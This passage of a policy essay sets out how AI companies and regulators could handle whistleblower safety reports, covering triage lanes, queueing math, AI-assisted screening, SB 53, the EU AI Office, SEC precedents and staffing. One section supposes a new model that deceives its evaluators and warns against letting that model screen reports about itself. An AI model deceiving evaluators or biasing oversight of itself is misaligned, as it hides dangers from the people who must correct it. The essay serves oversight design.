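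Company lawyers also have a conflict of interest, and the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially those run by a legal department. OpenAI has moved its coordinating role to Compliance, but AIWI finds it unclear how independent Compliance is from the legal team and executives. Lawyers can advise on the company's duties without deciding which reports to investigate. The conflict check has failed if accused managers often learn of a report before the investigator has secured any evidence.

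### How nuclear regulators sort technical concerns

The next step is triage. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees nuclear power plants, has sorted technical reports for decades. Under its Management Directive 8.8, *Management of Allegations*, a report counts as an allegation if it describes something improper or inadequate in work the NRC regulates, even though nobody has established whether it is true. The reporter does not have to prove the claim or name a broken rule.

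The NRC's Allegation Review Board, a panel of managers and specialists, normally meets within 30 days, or sooner if there may be an immediate danger. It considers how important the concern is for safety and decides how to pursue it. The NRC can send its own inspectors, refer suspected deliberate wrongdoing to its investigators, or ask the plant's owner to examine the problem and report back. Before asking the owner, staff consider whether the request could expose the reporter and whether the managers she accused would be the ones answering it. If they do ask, they evaluate the owner's answer.

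An AI company can borrow two parts of this process. It can have several people with different expertise make the first decision on a report, so that a single compliance lawyer cannot dismiss a shortened test as a scheduling matter. It can also give a report's separate claims to different people. A technical reviewer could check whether the engineer's test stopped early while a misconduct investigator examined whether someone had hidden that.

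The 30-day meeting is unsuitable for AI launches. Nuclear inspectors can also compare a pump or a weld with detailed engineering standards, while reviewers at an AI company may have to decide for themselves how much testing is enough. The AI reviewers will probably disagree more often, so the panel should record the reasons for each view.

### Why reports wait so long

Even a good triage panel can lose warnings in a queue. If reports arrive at random and a team investigates them one at a time, a simple formula gives the average time from arrival to closure:

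mean time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

A team that can close 10 reports a month and receives 8 closes each one an average of 1/(10 − 8), or half a month, after receiving it. The investigation takes about 3 of those 15 days, and the report spends the other 12 waiting. If arrivals rise to 9.5 a month, the average becomes 1/(10 − 9.5), or two months. An increase of less than a fifth in reports therefore quadruples the average time. At 10 or more arrivals a month, the backlog keeps growing.

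Backlogs form because investigators cannot carry unused time forward. A team with nothing to do one week still falls behind when six reports arrive the next, and a team with little spare capacity needs months to catch up.

The formula assumes that some investigations take much longer than others. If they all took exactly three days, the average time at 8 arrivals would be 9 days rather than 15. But the formula also assumes that reports arrive independently, and in an AI company many will probably arrive together just before a launch, which makes waits longer.

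If reports take 15 days on average, the company could also break the law. According to LawAI, SB 53 gives developers 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, and only 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In this model, 37 percent of reports take longer than the average, so a report that reveals such an incident could still be in the queue when the deadline passes. Triage staff therefore need to look for these incidents on the first day.

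The invented lab caught the largest number of serious reports when its screen passed nearly as many reports as the investigators could handle, but the formula shows that investigations would then be slow. With 58 reports a year and capacity for 60, an average report would take 1/(60 − 58) of a year, or six months. With 48 reports, it would take one month. A lab that needs answers before launches should therefore keep about a fifth of its capacity free, even though investigators will sometimes appear to have too little to do.

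### Urgent, technical and routine lanes

A company can shorten the wait for dangerous cases by sorting reports into separate queues. Reports belong in the urgent queue if the harm could soon happen or become impossible to undo. A warning about extinction in ten years may be extremely serious but not need a response the same day.

| Lane | Which reports | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Serious harm could occur before a normal review ends | A decision on temporary safeguards within hours |
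| Technical | A possible danger in a model, test or safeguard, with time to check | A technical reviewer within a week |
| Routine | Expenses, workplace disputes and similar matters | The department that normally handles them |

Suppose 8 reports a month arrive at a team that can handle 10, and the team sets aside other work whenever an urgent report comes in. The same formula then gives the average time for urgent reports, counting only urgent arrivals. The other reports wait longer.

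| Urgent reports among the 8 | Average time for urgent reports | Average time for the others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 15 days |
| 1 | 3.3 days | 17 days |
| 3 | 4.3 days | 21 days |
| 6 | 7.5 days | 38 days |

Marking one of the month's eight reports as urgent delays each of the others by less than two days. But if reviewers mark six as urgent, an urgent report takes more than twice as long and the others take over a month. A growing number of urgent reports is therefore a warning sign, whether dangers have increased or reviewers have become afraid to mark reports as non-urgent.

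Even 3.3 days is too slow for a launch three days away, so the urgent lane should only decide which temporary safeguards the company needs. The person on duty spends a few hours on that decision, and the full investigation then continues in the technical lane.

Creating separate teams for the urgent and technical lanes would be a mistake in a small company. If it split its team in half, each half could close 5 reports a month and might receive 4, so an average report would take 1/(5 − 4), or one month. A single team could work on whichever reports were waiting, so the average would be 1/(10 − 8), or half a month.

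Routine reports are different because other departments can handle them. If 3 of the 8 concern expenses or harassment, sending them to finance or human resources leaves 5, and the average falls to 6 days. Some of the reports sent away will contain a safety warning. For example, an employee who complains that her manager shouted at her may mention that he shouted because she refused to sign a test result. Staff in those departments need a quick way to send such a report back.

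### Merging duplicates without losing evidence

Merging reports about the same event also shortens the queue, but closing the duplicates unread can discard evidence that the first report was right. How much a duplicate matters depends on how the person who filed it learned of the event. Suppose the first report has an 8 percent chance of describing a real problem, and a second employee who examined the logs herself would be 4.5 times as likely to report a real problem as an imaginary one. Her report raises the chance to about 28 percent. If she had only heard the story from the first reporter, the chance would stay at 8 percent.

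The company should therefore keep each report as a separate record linked to a shared investigation, and note whether the reporter saw the evidence or only heard about it. Each reporter needs her own updates, and the investigator must not reveal one reporter's identity to another. A later report should be able to reopen a closed case. Suppose an earlier reviewer decided that the team had finished the test on other machines, and a new reporter says those machines were switched off that week. Closing her report as a duplicate would repeat the reviewer's mistake.

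The company should keep similar reports separate when they describe different events. Two teams may cut tests short for the same reason, such as a shortage of computers, and merging the reports would hide the pattern.

### Using AI to sort reports

Language models could do much of this work quickly. A model can group reports that mention the same test, translate them, point out missing details and draft questions for the reporter. It can also alert the person on duty when an urgent report arrives at 2 a.m.

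A model could be most useful for checking reports that the reviewer has dismissed. After the invented lab's campaign, its reviewer dismissed about 476 reports a year, including 0.5 serious ones on average. If a model flagged 80 percent of the serious reports in that pile and 5 percent of the others, people would have to reread about 24 reports a year, and the lab would recover an average of 0.4 serious ones. The model would find little if it made the same mistakes as the reviewer, such as overlooking short, hesitant reports.

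Letting a model close reports is much harder to justify. A person who spends 15 minutes on each of 600 reports a year needs 150 hours, or about three hours a week, which any large AI company can staff. The company also could not show that the model was safe to rely on. Even if the model correctly passed on all five serious reports in a test, five cases are too few to rule out that it would miss up to 45 percent of such reports in the long run.

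A model trained on the company's past decisions would also learn the mistakes in them. If compliance staff had always treated shortened tests as scheduling matters, the model would probably do the same. Employees could also learn which words get a report reviewed first and put them in every complaint.

At an AI company, a report may also concern the model that reads it. An employee might report that a new model deceives its evaluators, which SB 53 can treat as a critical safety incident. If that same model screens reports, the company would be relying on it to judge the warning. An older, simpler model is a better choice. It should run on isolated machines, because its stored inputs would contain the reports, and the engineers who maintain it may be the people accused in them.

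A sensible limit is to let AI move a report up the queue but never move it down or remove it. Reviewers who begin to agree with nearly every AI suggestion have probably stopped reading the reports themselves.

### Investigating while the launch approaches

The technical reviewer must be able to understand the evidence but must not be someone who produced it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes answers from three companies on how their whistleblowing staff get technical help. All three said these staff could consult the company's own AI experts in confidence, and one also had AI experts on the whistleblowing team. None reported a standing agreement with outside specialists or a budget to hire them without management's approval.

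Internal experts can start immediately, but in a small company they may have helped design the test. Outside experts are more independent, but if the company starts looking for one only after the report arrives, contracts and security checks could take up the remaining days. The company should choose two or three in advance and clear them to see confidential material. Findings that include only the accused team's explanations suggest that the reviewer lacked skill or access.

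The reviewer should start with the easiest questions: whether the run stopped after five days, whether the team finished it elsewhere, and whether the person approving the launch knew. Somebody with direct access to the logs may be able to answer all three in an afternoon. It is harder to judge whether the missing nine days matter, and the first three answers may make that unnecessary.

While investigating a report, the company needs safeguards in proportion to the evidence. Preserving the logs might cost $1,000. If that could avoid a $100 million loss, it is worth doing even when the chance of avoiding the loss is only 0.001 percent. The company should therefore preserve the logs for almost every technical report, before the accused team hears about it.

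Holding a launch requires more justification. Suppose each day of delay costs $2 million. If the engineer is right that the chance of danger is 20 percent, finishing the test would avoid an expected loss of $20 million but take nine days, which would cost $18 million. That barely justifies the delay, and at a slightly lower probability it would not be worthwhile. A one-day hold to read the logs is much easier to defend, because the company may learn that the team finished the test elsewhere and launch the next day.

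The company could also take steps short of stopping the launch, such as releasing the model to a small group of customers or turning off the features the unfinished test was meant to examine. If the company regularly goes ahead with launches while urgent reports about them are still open, it isn't applying its safeguards in practice.

### Decision, reply and appeal

Investigators who confirm a safety concern usually need someone else to stop the launch. At OpenAI, Compliance can take a concern to the Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leaders can overrule that group, a power the Future of Life Institute has urged OpenAI to remove. The institute also finds it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the company's executives. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision on whether a risk assessment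 is adequate.

Giving executives the final decision has some merit, because they can weigh the danger against other consequences and remain accountable for the result. But the executives who want the launch will also decide whether a warning justifies stopping it. A company could let the technical reviewer impose a short hold, perhaps 48 hours, which only the board's safety committee could lift early. This would prevent executives from ignoring a warning until it was too late, without letting the reviewer block a product indefinitely.

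The written decision should state whether the investigator confirmed the claim, disproved it or could not tell. It should then record what the company will do and who decided. Taking no action on a confirmed report is sometimes reasonable, but someone should have to sign that decision.

The reply should tell the reporter what the reviewer checked. She can assess a statement such as "The team completed the remaining nine days on other machines, and the reviewer has seen the results", but not "we take safety seriously". Where possible, she should see the factual findings before the case closes, because she may notice that the reviewer examined the wrong run.

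Ignoring internal reports can push employees to go public. The Future of Life Institute describes an Alibaba employee who in 2021 publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault after the company had ignored her internal complaints. Alibaba acted only when her post spread widely. It dismissed the manager and later dismissed her too.

An appeal gives a dissatisfied reporter another option inside the company. AIWI found no appeal process in OpenAI's policy, and no direct route to the board's safety committee for someone who disagrees with the outcome. The usual objection is that people will appeal every unwelcome decision, which is a serious concern when capacity is short. If reporters appealed a fifth of the 8 cases a month and the same team reheard them in full, its load would rise to 9.6 cases a month, and a case would take two and a half months on average instead of half a month.

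The company can avoid most of this extra work by limiting the grounds for appeal. A reporter could appeal if she has new evidence, if the reviewer overlooked a fact in her report, or if someone with a conflict of interest took part. Someone who was not involved in the first decision would read the file, usually in an hour or two, and reopen the case only if one of these grounds applied. If that person reopens many cases, the first reviews are too careless. If nobody ever appeals, employees may be satisfied or may not know that they can appeal.

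An appeal made before a launch has to go straight to the board's safety committee, and the committee has to answer while the company can still stop the launch. The reporter should also be able to appeal when the company misses its own deadline, since otherwise the company could avoid an appeal by never reaching a decision. If the committee does not answer in time, the reporter may need to go to an outside authority, which OpenAI's policy allows reporters to do at any point without telling the company.

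## Building the regulator's channel and linking it to the company's

An outside authority can help the engineer only if its staff understand her report and can act on it before the launch. Financial authorities have failed at this in two opposite ways. The SEC received good warnings about an enormous fraud and investigated them badly. Anti-money-laundering agencies receive so many reports that they follow up on only a small share.

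### Sixteen years of warnings about Bernard Madoff

In December 2008, Bernard Madoff confessed to running a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. The SEC had received six substantive complaints about his business since June 1992, according to 2009 findings by its Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, reported in beSpacific's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme*. The agency carried out three examinations and two investigations, but the Inspector General judged none of them thorough or competent. He found no sign that Madoff had corrupted anyone.

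So the complaints passed triage, and the failure came afterwards. Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff* reports that some of the junior staff on the case did not understand options trading or Ponzi schemes, and that staff accepted Madoff's confusing answers. Passages reprinted in Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC’s Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure* add that the SEC never checked his trades with an independent third party. In 2006 Madoff gave investigators his account number at the depository that holds most American shares. He later told the Inspector General that he had expected them to call the depository and catch him within days, but nobody called. An investigator would make the same mistake by asking the head of testing whether the team finished the run and never checking the logs.

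Khuzami and Walsh (2009), in *Testimony Concerning the SEC's Failure to Identify the Bernard L. Madoff Ponzi*, told the Senate that the agency was creating five specialist units and recruiting people who had worked in the markets. Examiners now had to confirm assets with customers, trading partners and the firms that held the assets. Supervisors would review every open case each quarter, and examiners whom a firm tried to intimidate could call a senior lawyer directly.

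The SEC also rebuilt its system for receiving tips. Its eleven regional offices had each filed their own tips where the others could not see them, according to Ponzitracker's *SEC Unveils System Designed to Catch the Next Madoff*, so two offices could hold complaints about the same person without knowing it. A new Office of Market Intelligence took over the sorting, and a shared database followed in March 2011. At least two lawyers now evaluate each tip, according to the National Law Review, which warns tipsters not to expect updates.

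That first reading alone takes a lot of work. The SEC receives about 35,000 online forms and 170 paper ones a year, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Refines Online System for Reporting Financial Tips* (2025). If two lawyers each spend 15 minutes on every form, the reading would take about 17,600 hours a year, the full-time work of nearly 12 people.

A shared database also contains only what staff enter. In fiscal 2020 the SEC's ombudsman, who helps investors with complaints, told nearly all callers to file their own tips instead of logging them as the rules required, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former SEC Ombudsman Misled Congress and IG, Probe Alleges*. Some of those callers probably never filed. Staff who answer the phone at an AI regulator should write down each report during the call.

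It is hard to tell how much the reforms improved detection. Khuzami and Walsh pointed out that the SEC had obtained 57 emergency restraining orders since late January 2009, up from 25 in the same months of 2008. The agency was more active, but nobody knows how many frauds it still missed.

### Banks that report too much

American banks must file a suspicious activity report when they suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves money laundering or certain other crimes. The Treasury's financial-crime office, FinCEN, received about 4.6 million of these reports from banks and other financial firms in fiscal 2023, or about 12,600 a day. Banks normally face no penalty for reporting an innocent customer, but they risk a large one for failing to report. TD Bank agreed in October 2024 to pay about $3 billion over failures that included unreported suspicious transactions.

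A 2018 survey of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, found that law enforcement had followed up on a median of 4 percent of reports. Banks gain from showing that the system is wasteful, and the figure understates how much the reports are used, because investigators who already suspect someone can search the database for that person's name without contacting the bank. But most reports clearly do not start an investigation.

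The economist Előd Takáts explained how this can happen in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). In his model, a bank knows how suspicious a transaction is, but the government learns only whether the bank reported it. Let c be the cost of filing a report, F the fine for an unreported crime and d the chance that the government discovers the crime. A bank that cares only about its own costs files a report when the probability p that a transaction is criminal satisfies

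p > c / (d × F)

This resembles the lab's threshold for investigating a report, but the bank weighs the cost against its own fine instead of the harm to others. The bank also has no reason to consider how many reports the government can investigate.

Suppose filing a report costs $200 and the government discovers 10 percent of unreported crimes. The banks see 1,000 transactions that each have a 30 percent chance of being criminal, 10,000 with a 2 percent chance and 500,000 with a 0.02 percent chance. The government can investigate 2,000 reports and picks them at random because they all look alike.

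| Fine for an unreported crime | Banks report anything above | Reports | Crimes among them | Crimes the government investigates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $10,000 | 20% | 1,000 | 300 | 300 |
| $200,000 | 1% | 11,000 | 500 | 91 |
| $20 million | 0.01% | 511,000 | 600 | 2 |

Some fine is necessary because banks would report nothing without one. But with each further increase, banks report more suspected crimes while the government detects fewer actual ones. At the highest fine, banks report everything, so they have no reason to examine their customers carefully, and the government can no longer rely on their judgment.

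Takáts proposed lower fines, or a fee for each report. With the $200,000 fine, an $1,800 fee would raise the banks' threshold from 1 to 10 percent and remove the 10,000 weak reports. He also found that American banks filed many more reports after the government put more pressure on them in the early 2000s, while money laundering prosecutions fell. This fits the model, although the government was also moving investigators to terrorism cases then.

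In AI, the model applies to companies more than to employees. Under SB 53, a developer that fails to tell the state about a critical safety incident risks a penalty of up to $1 million, while one that reports a trivial event risks very little. If a report costs $20,000 to prepare and the state would discover half of all unreported incidents, a developer gains by reporting anything with more than a 4 percent chance of counting as an incident. The state can handle that many reports while there are only a few large developers. With a $100 million penalty, the threshold would fall to 0.04 percent, and developers might report every odd log entry. Lawmakers who want larger penalties should reserve them for concealing serious incidents, and should make companies state how serious and how certain each incident is, so that officials can rank the reports.

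The model also gives a good reason not to fine employees who keep quiet. An engineer who could be fined for not reporting would file every doubt to protect herself, and a reviewer could no longer tell which ones seriously worried her.

### Where an AI safety report can go

No authority in December 2026 combines clear legal power over AI dangers, technical staff and protection for a reporter in California.

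California's attorney general is the main outside recipient of reports from employees in the state. The office can sue a developer that breaches SB 53, but LawAI finds that it has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law. The office must also refer calls to its whistleblower hotline to the appropriate authority, which may not exist for a danger that breaks no law.

The state's Office of Emergency Services collects incident reports from developers and the public, but according to LawAI it lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, suggest the office could gain influence through its power to specify what companies must include in their risk assessments. It could require them to describe dangers that would otherwise reach the state only through a whistleblower.

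AI expertise is scarce in both offices. Ganz and Koch write that it "barely exists" in California's government, though the attorney general has announced plans to hire an AI expert. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which Koch founded, surveyed staff at leading AI companies, and every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. People who answer a whistleblowing group's survey may be unusually worried, but their doubts would stop them from reporting even if those doubts were mistaken.

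The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, opened an encrypted whistleblower tool on 24 November 2025. The EU Whistleblower Directive, which protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws, began to cover the AI Act only on 2 August 2026. In the eight months between, the Directive protected people who used the tool only if the breach they reported also fell under another law on its list, such as one on product safety.

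Since that August the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model, and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If its own evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, it can also require the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the European market, without having to prove a breach.

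The Directive protects people who report breaches, including likely future ones, but not those who report every kind of danger, so the reporter's protection is narrower than the Commission's power. It also offers little to an engineer in San Francisco, since a European court cannot easily reinstate her in a California job. SB 53 protects warnings of catastrophic risk made to the attorney general or a federal authority, but not those made to the AI Office.

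No federal body has established authority over catastrophic AI risks, according to LawAI. The Commerce Department set up its Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 to test models in voluntary cooperation with developers. The White House has an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which negotiates commitments with the companies but appears to have no power to enforce them.

| Recipient | What it can do to a developer | Technical knowledge | If no law was broken |
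|---|---|---|---|
| California attorney general | Sue for breaches of SB 53 | Hiring an AI expert | No clear mandate to act |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Collect incident reports, specify assessments | Little so far | Can record the danger but not clearly order a remedy |
| EU AI Office | Demand documents, test models, seek fines | Own technical staff and a scientific panel | Can require a remedy for a serious systemic risk |
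| SEC | Demand documents, seek penalties for misleading investors | Strong in finance | Cannot penalise anyone |
| White House task force | Ask for voluntary commitments | Can draw on other agencies | Can try to persuade the company |

In California, the engineer's best option is therefore still to report that the company broke a promise it made in its safety framework. If there is no broken promise to report, an official can telephone the company, but the company can launch anyway.

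An office that mainly refers reports elsewhere can still be useful. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, runs a hotline called FraudNet. The GAO says FraudNet passed more than 2,100 allegations to about 60 other bodies in fiscal 2024. Analysts flagged about 590 complaints as duplicates, and in over 270 cases the person had already written to another body. FraudNet generally does not refer such complaints again, which saves work but is safe only if the other body is investigating. California's two offices and the AI Office could prevent reports from going uninvestigated in this way by sharing a case number and naming one of them as responsible.

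### Misleading investors about safety

Securities law gives some employees another way to report concerns. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched its initial public offering on 19 November 2026 and raised more than $81 billion. American law already barred the company from deceiving investors about facts that mattered to them. As a listed company, it must also make regular public filings, which give employees more statements to check. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act now protects its staff if they report fraud on shareholders, as it already protected staff at Google and Meta.

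A company that discloses a risk to investors is largely protected against later complaints that it didn't warn them. Anthropic, for example, told investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to the Associated Press's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026). But a company may mislead investors if it describes a problem as a possibility when it has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders of Google's parent company, Alphabet, pursue a claim that the company had done this with a flaw that exposed users' data.

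Suppose the engineer works for a listed company whose annual report states that it completes every dangerous-capability test before launch. Her logs would contradict that statement, which is specific enough to disprove, unlike "We take safety seriously." The SEC would have to establish only whether the test ran for its full length, whether the company knew, and whether investors would care, not how dangerous the model was.

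The SEC created a unit for fraud involving new technologies in February 2025, but by March 2026 its current leadership had charged only one AI-related fraud, according to Debevoise. A case also takes years and ends in a penalty, so the SEC can punish a false safety claim but will rarely stop a launch. A regulator that receives a tip about such a claim should pass the technical part to an AI office the same day.

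The law also gives employees a reason to skip the company's channel. The Supreme Court decided in 2018 that the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the SEC's reward programme and allows double back pay, protects only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who tells only her managers has to rely on the weaker Sarbanes-Oxley remedies.

### Auditors under the White House Accord

Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They have since agreed on dates, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form a team that monitors model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical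 safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

An outside auditor could be a good recipient for the engineer's report because it would have access to the company's systems and no launch to protect. But none of these commitments lets employees report to the auditor or protects them if they do, and California's law probably does not protect them either.

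The auditor's staff may be no better protected. Ganz and Koch write that legislators removed protections for outside evaluators from SB 53 at the last minute, so a confidentiality agreement can stop an evaluator from telling a regulator, or even the company's board, about a danger. The company also chooses and pays its auditor. Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO* who audits the auditors, though Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and could gain from stricter requirements.

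A company could solve much of this in the auditor's contract by letting any worker contact the auditor, letting the auditor tell the board committee and the regulator about a serious danger, and promising not to retaliate against the worker or the auditor. The control standards may be more useful to employees than the audits, because if a company writes the standards into its published safety framework, employees can report any failure to follow them as a breach.

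### What happened to reports at Germany's central office

Germany opened a central external reporting office in July 2023 to comply with the EU Directive. It takes reports about employers of every kind, checks briefly whether each is plausible and within the law's scope, and sends suitable ones to a prosecutor or supervisory authority. In *Corporate Control Through External Whistleblowing*, Kölbel (2026) analysed the reports from the office's first 18 months as they stood at the end of February 2025.

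| Stage | Reports |
|---|---|
| Received | 2,212 |
| Closed by the office | 1,216 |
| Passed to a prosecutor or supervisor | 298 |
| Known to have led to an investigation | 115 |
| Known to have led to a measure or sanction | 7 |

Weak evidence explains only a small part of why 2,212 reports produced just seven results, so the low yield doesn't show that most reports were false alarms. The office closed 918 reports without passing them on. It rejected 122 of these for lack of plausibility or evidence, and 543 because they fell outside the whistleblower law, often because they concerned neighbours or other private matters. Most of the remaining 253 were closed for other or unrecorded reasons, and a significant share of them were closed to keep the reporter's identity secret.

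The office drops some cases to keep reporters' names secret because it cannot investigate them itself. Once it passes a report to a prosecutor, the prosecutor can ask for the reporter's name, and the company may later read it in the case file. Staff therefore ask the reporter's permission first. If she refuses or does not answer, they usually drop the case unless it is very important. An AI office with its own investigators would lose fewer warnings for this reason.

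The number of results will probably rise, because the office had not finished with 996 reports. It also hears only occasionally what other authorities do with the reports it passes on. Kölbel's interviews with staff suggest that the number is also low because most of the reported offences were of low or medium severity. Companies with at least 50 employees must run their own channels, and Kölbel thinks these may attract many of the more informative reports. A regulator for AI should require every body that receives a referral to report the outcome, or it will not know whether its channel works.

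### Company first, free choice or a deadline

The rules for moving between the two channels determine which warnings the regulator receives and when. The table compares how three possible rules would apply to the engineer three days before launch.

| Rule | Who decides when she may go outside | What happens to her report |
|---|---|---|
| Company first | The company, through how it responds | She may wait for an answer until after the launch |
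| Free choice | The engineer | She can report at once, perhaps about something the company could explain in an hour |
| Outside after a deadline or in an emergency | The law | She can report at once if she is right that it is an emergency |

Requiring people to report to the company first sends their questions to those who can answer fastest, and spares the regulator reports about problems the company would have fixed. German courts applied a similar rule before the 2023 law, accepting external reports only in special circumstances, such as when an internal report would have been ineffective. But according to research that Kölbel reviews, people often give up when their internal reports fail. The rule also gives a company the chance to suppress a warning before the regulator sees it.

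SB 53, the EU Directive and the SEC's programme all let employees choose whether to report to their company or to the regulator first. According to figures cited by Nyreröd and Spagnolo, most SEC whistleblowers had told their company first although no rule required it, despite companies' fear of being bypassed. The SEC encourages internal reporting by allowing a larger award for people who use their company's channel. The German records are less clear, because two-thirds of a sample of 272 reports do not show what happened beforehand. In that sample, 41 people had told a superior and only 6 had used an internal reporting office.

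The EU Directive protects people who go public if the authority has not taken appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases, or if there is an imminent danger to the public. Three months is too long to wait before a launch, so the engineer would have to rely on the exception for imminent danger. She would have to predict whether a judge would later agree that a shortened test was an emergency, and if she guessed wrong, she could lose her job without a remedy.

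It is better to let employees choose freely between the two channels and impose the deadlines on the company and the regulator. When a report arrives, the regulator should first ask whether the company already knows. If the danger is not urgent and the company does not know about it, the regulator can, with the reporter's agreement, send the company a question that does not identify her and require an answer within, say, ten working days. If the danger is urgent, the regulator should ask the company for the evidence itself and set a deadline in hours.

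In the engineer's case, an official could call her the day she reports and ask the company for the logs of its last four tests by the next morning. If the logs show that the team finished the run on other machines, the official can close the case before launch and tell her so. If they don't, the regulator still has two days to question the person approving the release.

To avoid exposing an employee who reports a concern, the regulator should routinely collect the same records from every large developer before every major launch. A company that confirms a critical incident through its own channel also has to tell the state, and should give the case number so that the regulator does not count the employee's report as a second incident.

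### Sharing technical evidence safely

An employee who copies test results onto a memory stick may give her employer a legitimate reason to dismiss her. She could also leak trade secrets, or instructions that would help someone build a weapon. She can avoid most of these risks by telling the regulator where the evidence is instead of bringing it. An official with the power to demand documents needs only the name of the test, the dates and the system that stores the logs. Evidence obtained this way is also better, because the company cannot claim that she altered the files.

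Her first message should contain even less. She can write that a dangerous-capability test at a large developer ended early and that the launch is in three days, and leave out the model's name until someone gives her a secure way to send it. The regulator should then decide who needs the details. A lawyer checking whether the report falls under SB 53 does not need to read the model's answers about pathogens. Specialists can examine those at the company's offices, on its machines.

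American law offers some protection. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official, but only to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. It therefore doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law, or disclosures to the EU AI Office. California's SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law, so competitors and journalists cannot obtain them through records requests.

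Few engineers know these rules, and a mistake made before the report is hard to undo. Support groups try to help at that stage. AIWI offers free legal and technical advice, according to Ganz and Koch. Through its Third Opinion service, an insider can anonymously ask independent experts a question without revealing confidential information. The engineer might ask whether results from five days of a two-week test can support a claim that a model is safe. If the experts answer that such tests usually peak in the first two days, she may decide not to report, and nobody has to investigate. If the experts are worried too, she can write a stronger report.

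Psst, another nonprofit, runs an encrypted "safe" where technology workers can leave information before deciding what to do with it. Its lawyers look for deposits about the same problem. One person may know that a test stopped early and another that the release summary left this out, and neither may want to report alone. Together they can submit a more complete warning, with less risk that the company traces it to one of them. Waiting for a match delays the warning, so the safe is better suited to problems that develop over months than to an imminent launch.

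These groups are not authorities, and telling one of them about a danger generally does not count as a protected report. An employee should speak to one of the group's lawyers before giving confidential details to anyone else there. A regulator could help by publishing a list of independent lawyers it has cleared to handle sensitive technical material, and by paying for the first few hours of advice.

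### How many people a specialist office needs

The attorney general's planned AI expert would be a start, but one person cannot run such a channel. Estimating the size of a small specialist office requires a few assumptions. If 30,000 people work for the large developers and their contractors, and one in a hundred sends a report outside the company each year, the office would receive 300 reports from them. That rate is generous, because the median organisation in NAVEX's data received about one web or hotline report per hundred employees through its own channel. Suppose the public sends another 900, most of them irrelevant.

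| Task | Reports a year | Hours for each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reading by two people | 1,200 | 1 | 1,200 |
| Questions to the reporter | 300 | 4 | 1,200 |
| Technical check | 100 | 30 | 3,000 |
| Full investigation | 20 | 300 | 6,000 |
| Referral and reply | 1,200 | 0.5 | 600 |
| **Total** | | | **12,000** |

If each person has 1,500 hours a year for casework, the office needs 8 people. Keeping a fifth of its capacity free for urgent reports raises that to 10 people, who could also share evening and weekend duty without exhausting anyone. Technical checks and half the work on full investigations require someone who understands model testing, so about 5 of the 10 should be technical specialists. The others could be 3 investigators and 2 lawyers. With a director and a security engineer, the office would have 12 staff.

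A 12-person office would cost $4.8 million a year, at $400,000 a person including equipment and secure premises. That is worthwhile if the office prevents one $100 million loss every 20 years. Hiring may be harder than finding the money, since the specialists could earn far more at the companies they would investigate. The office could borrow some from universities and national laboratories for a year or two, and should keep former AI company staff away from cases about their old employer.

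The German office provides a rough check on this estimate. If it had eight case handlers, one more than Kölbel interviewed, each closed about 90 reports a year. At that pace, 1,200 reports would occupy 13 people before anyone had done a full investigation. The estimate for the AI office is lower because it assumes that staff can dismiss most of the public's reports quickly. If each of those 900 reports took three hours instead of one and a half, the office would need about one more person. If full investigations doubled to 40, the office would need five more people. A government planning such an office should therefore base its staffing more on how many serious cases it wants to investigate properly than on how many tips it expects.

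## Checking whether the channel is missing warnings

An office with enough staff can still miss warnings. The number of reports and the substantiation rate are the easiest figures to collect, but both can look good at a lab where most dangers go unreported.

### Figures that look good either way

The number of reports a lab receives and confirms doesn't show how many warnings its channel misses. Suppose two labs each receive 40 reports in a year and confirm 20. If employees noticed 22 real problems at the first lab and 80 at the second, then 2 went unreported at the first and 60 at the second, yet both labs would publish the same figures. A fall in reports is just as ambiguous, because staff may have fewer concerns or may be afraid to report them after seeing a colleague lose her job.

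A high substantiation rate may mean that employees write good reports, or that the reviewer passes only reports that seem certain. After its campaign, the invented lab received 600 reports a year, 5 of them serious, and 4 percent of its investigations found a serious danger. If the same reviewer became so strict that only one in a thousand of the other reports passed, investigators would receive about three reports every two years. Of these, 58 percent would be serious, but the lab would miss more than four of its five serious reports each year.

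Such figures become even less reliable when somebody's bonus depends on them, a problem that economists call Goodhart's law. Staff can meet each of these targets without telling a lie:

| Target | An easy way to meet it |
|---|---|
| Fewer reports | Tell staff to settle concerns with their managers |
| More reports | Log every question as a report |
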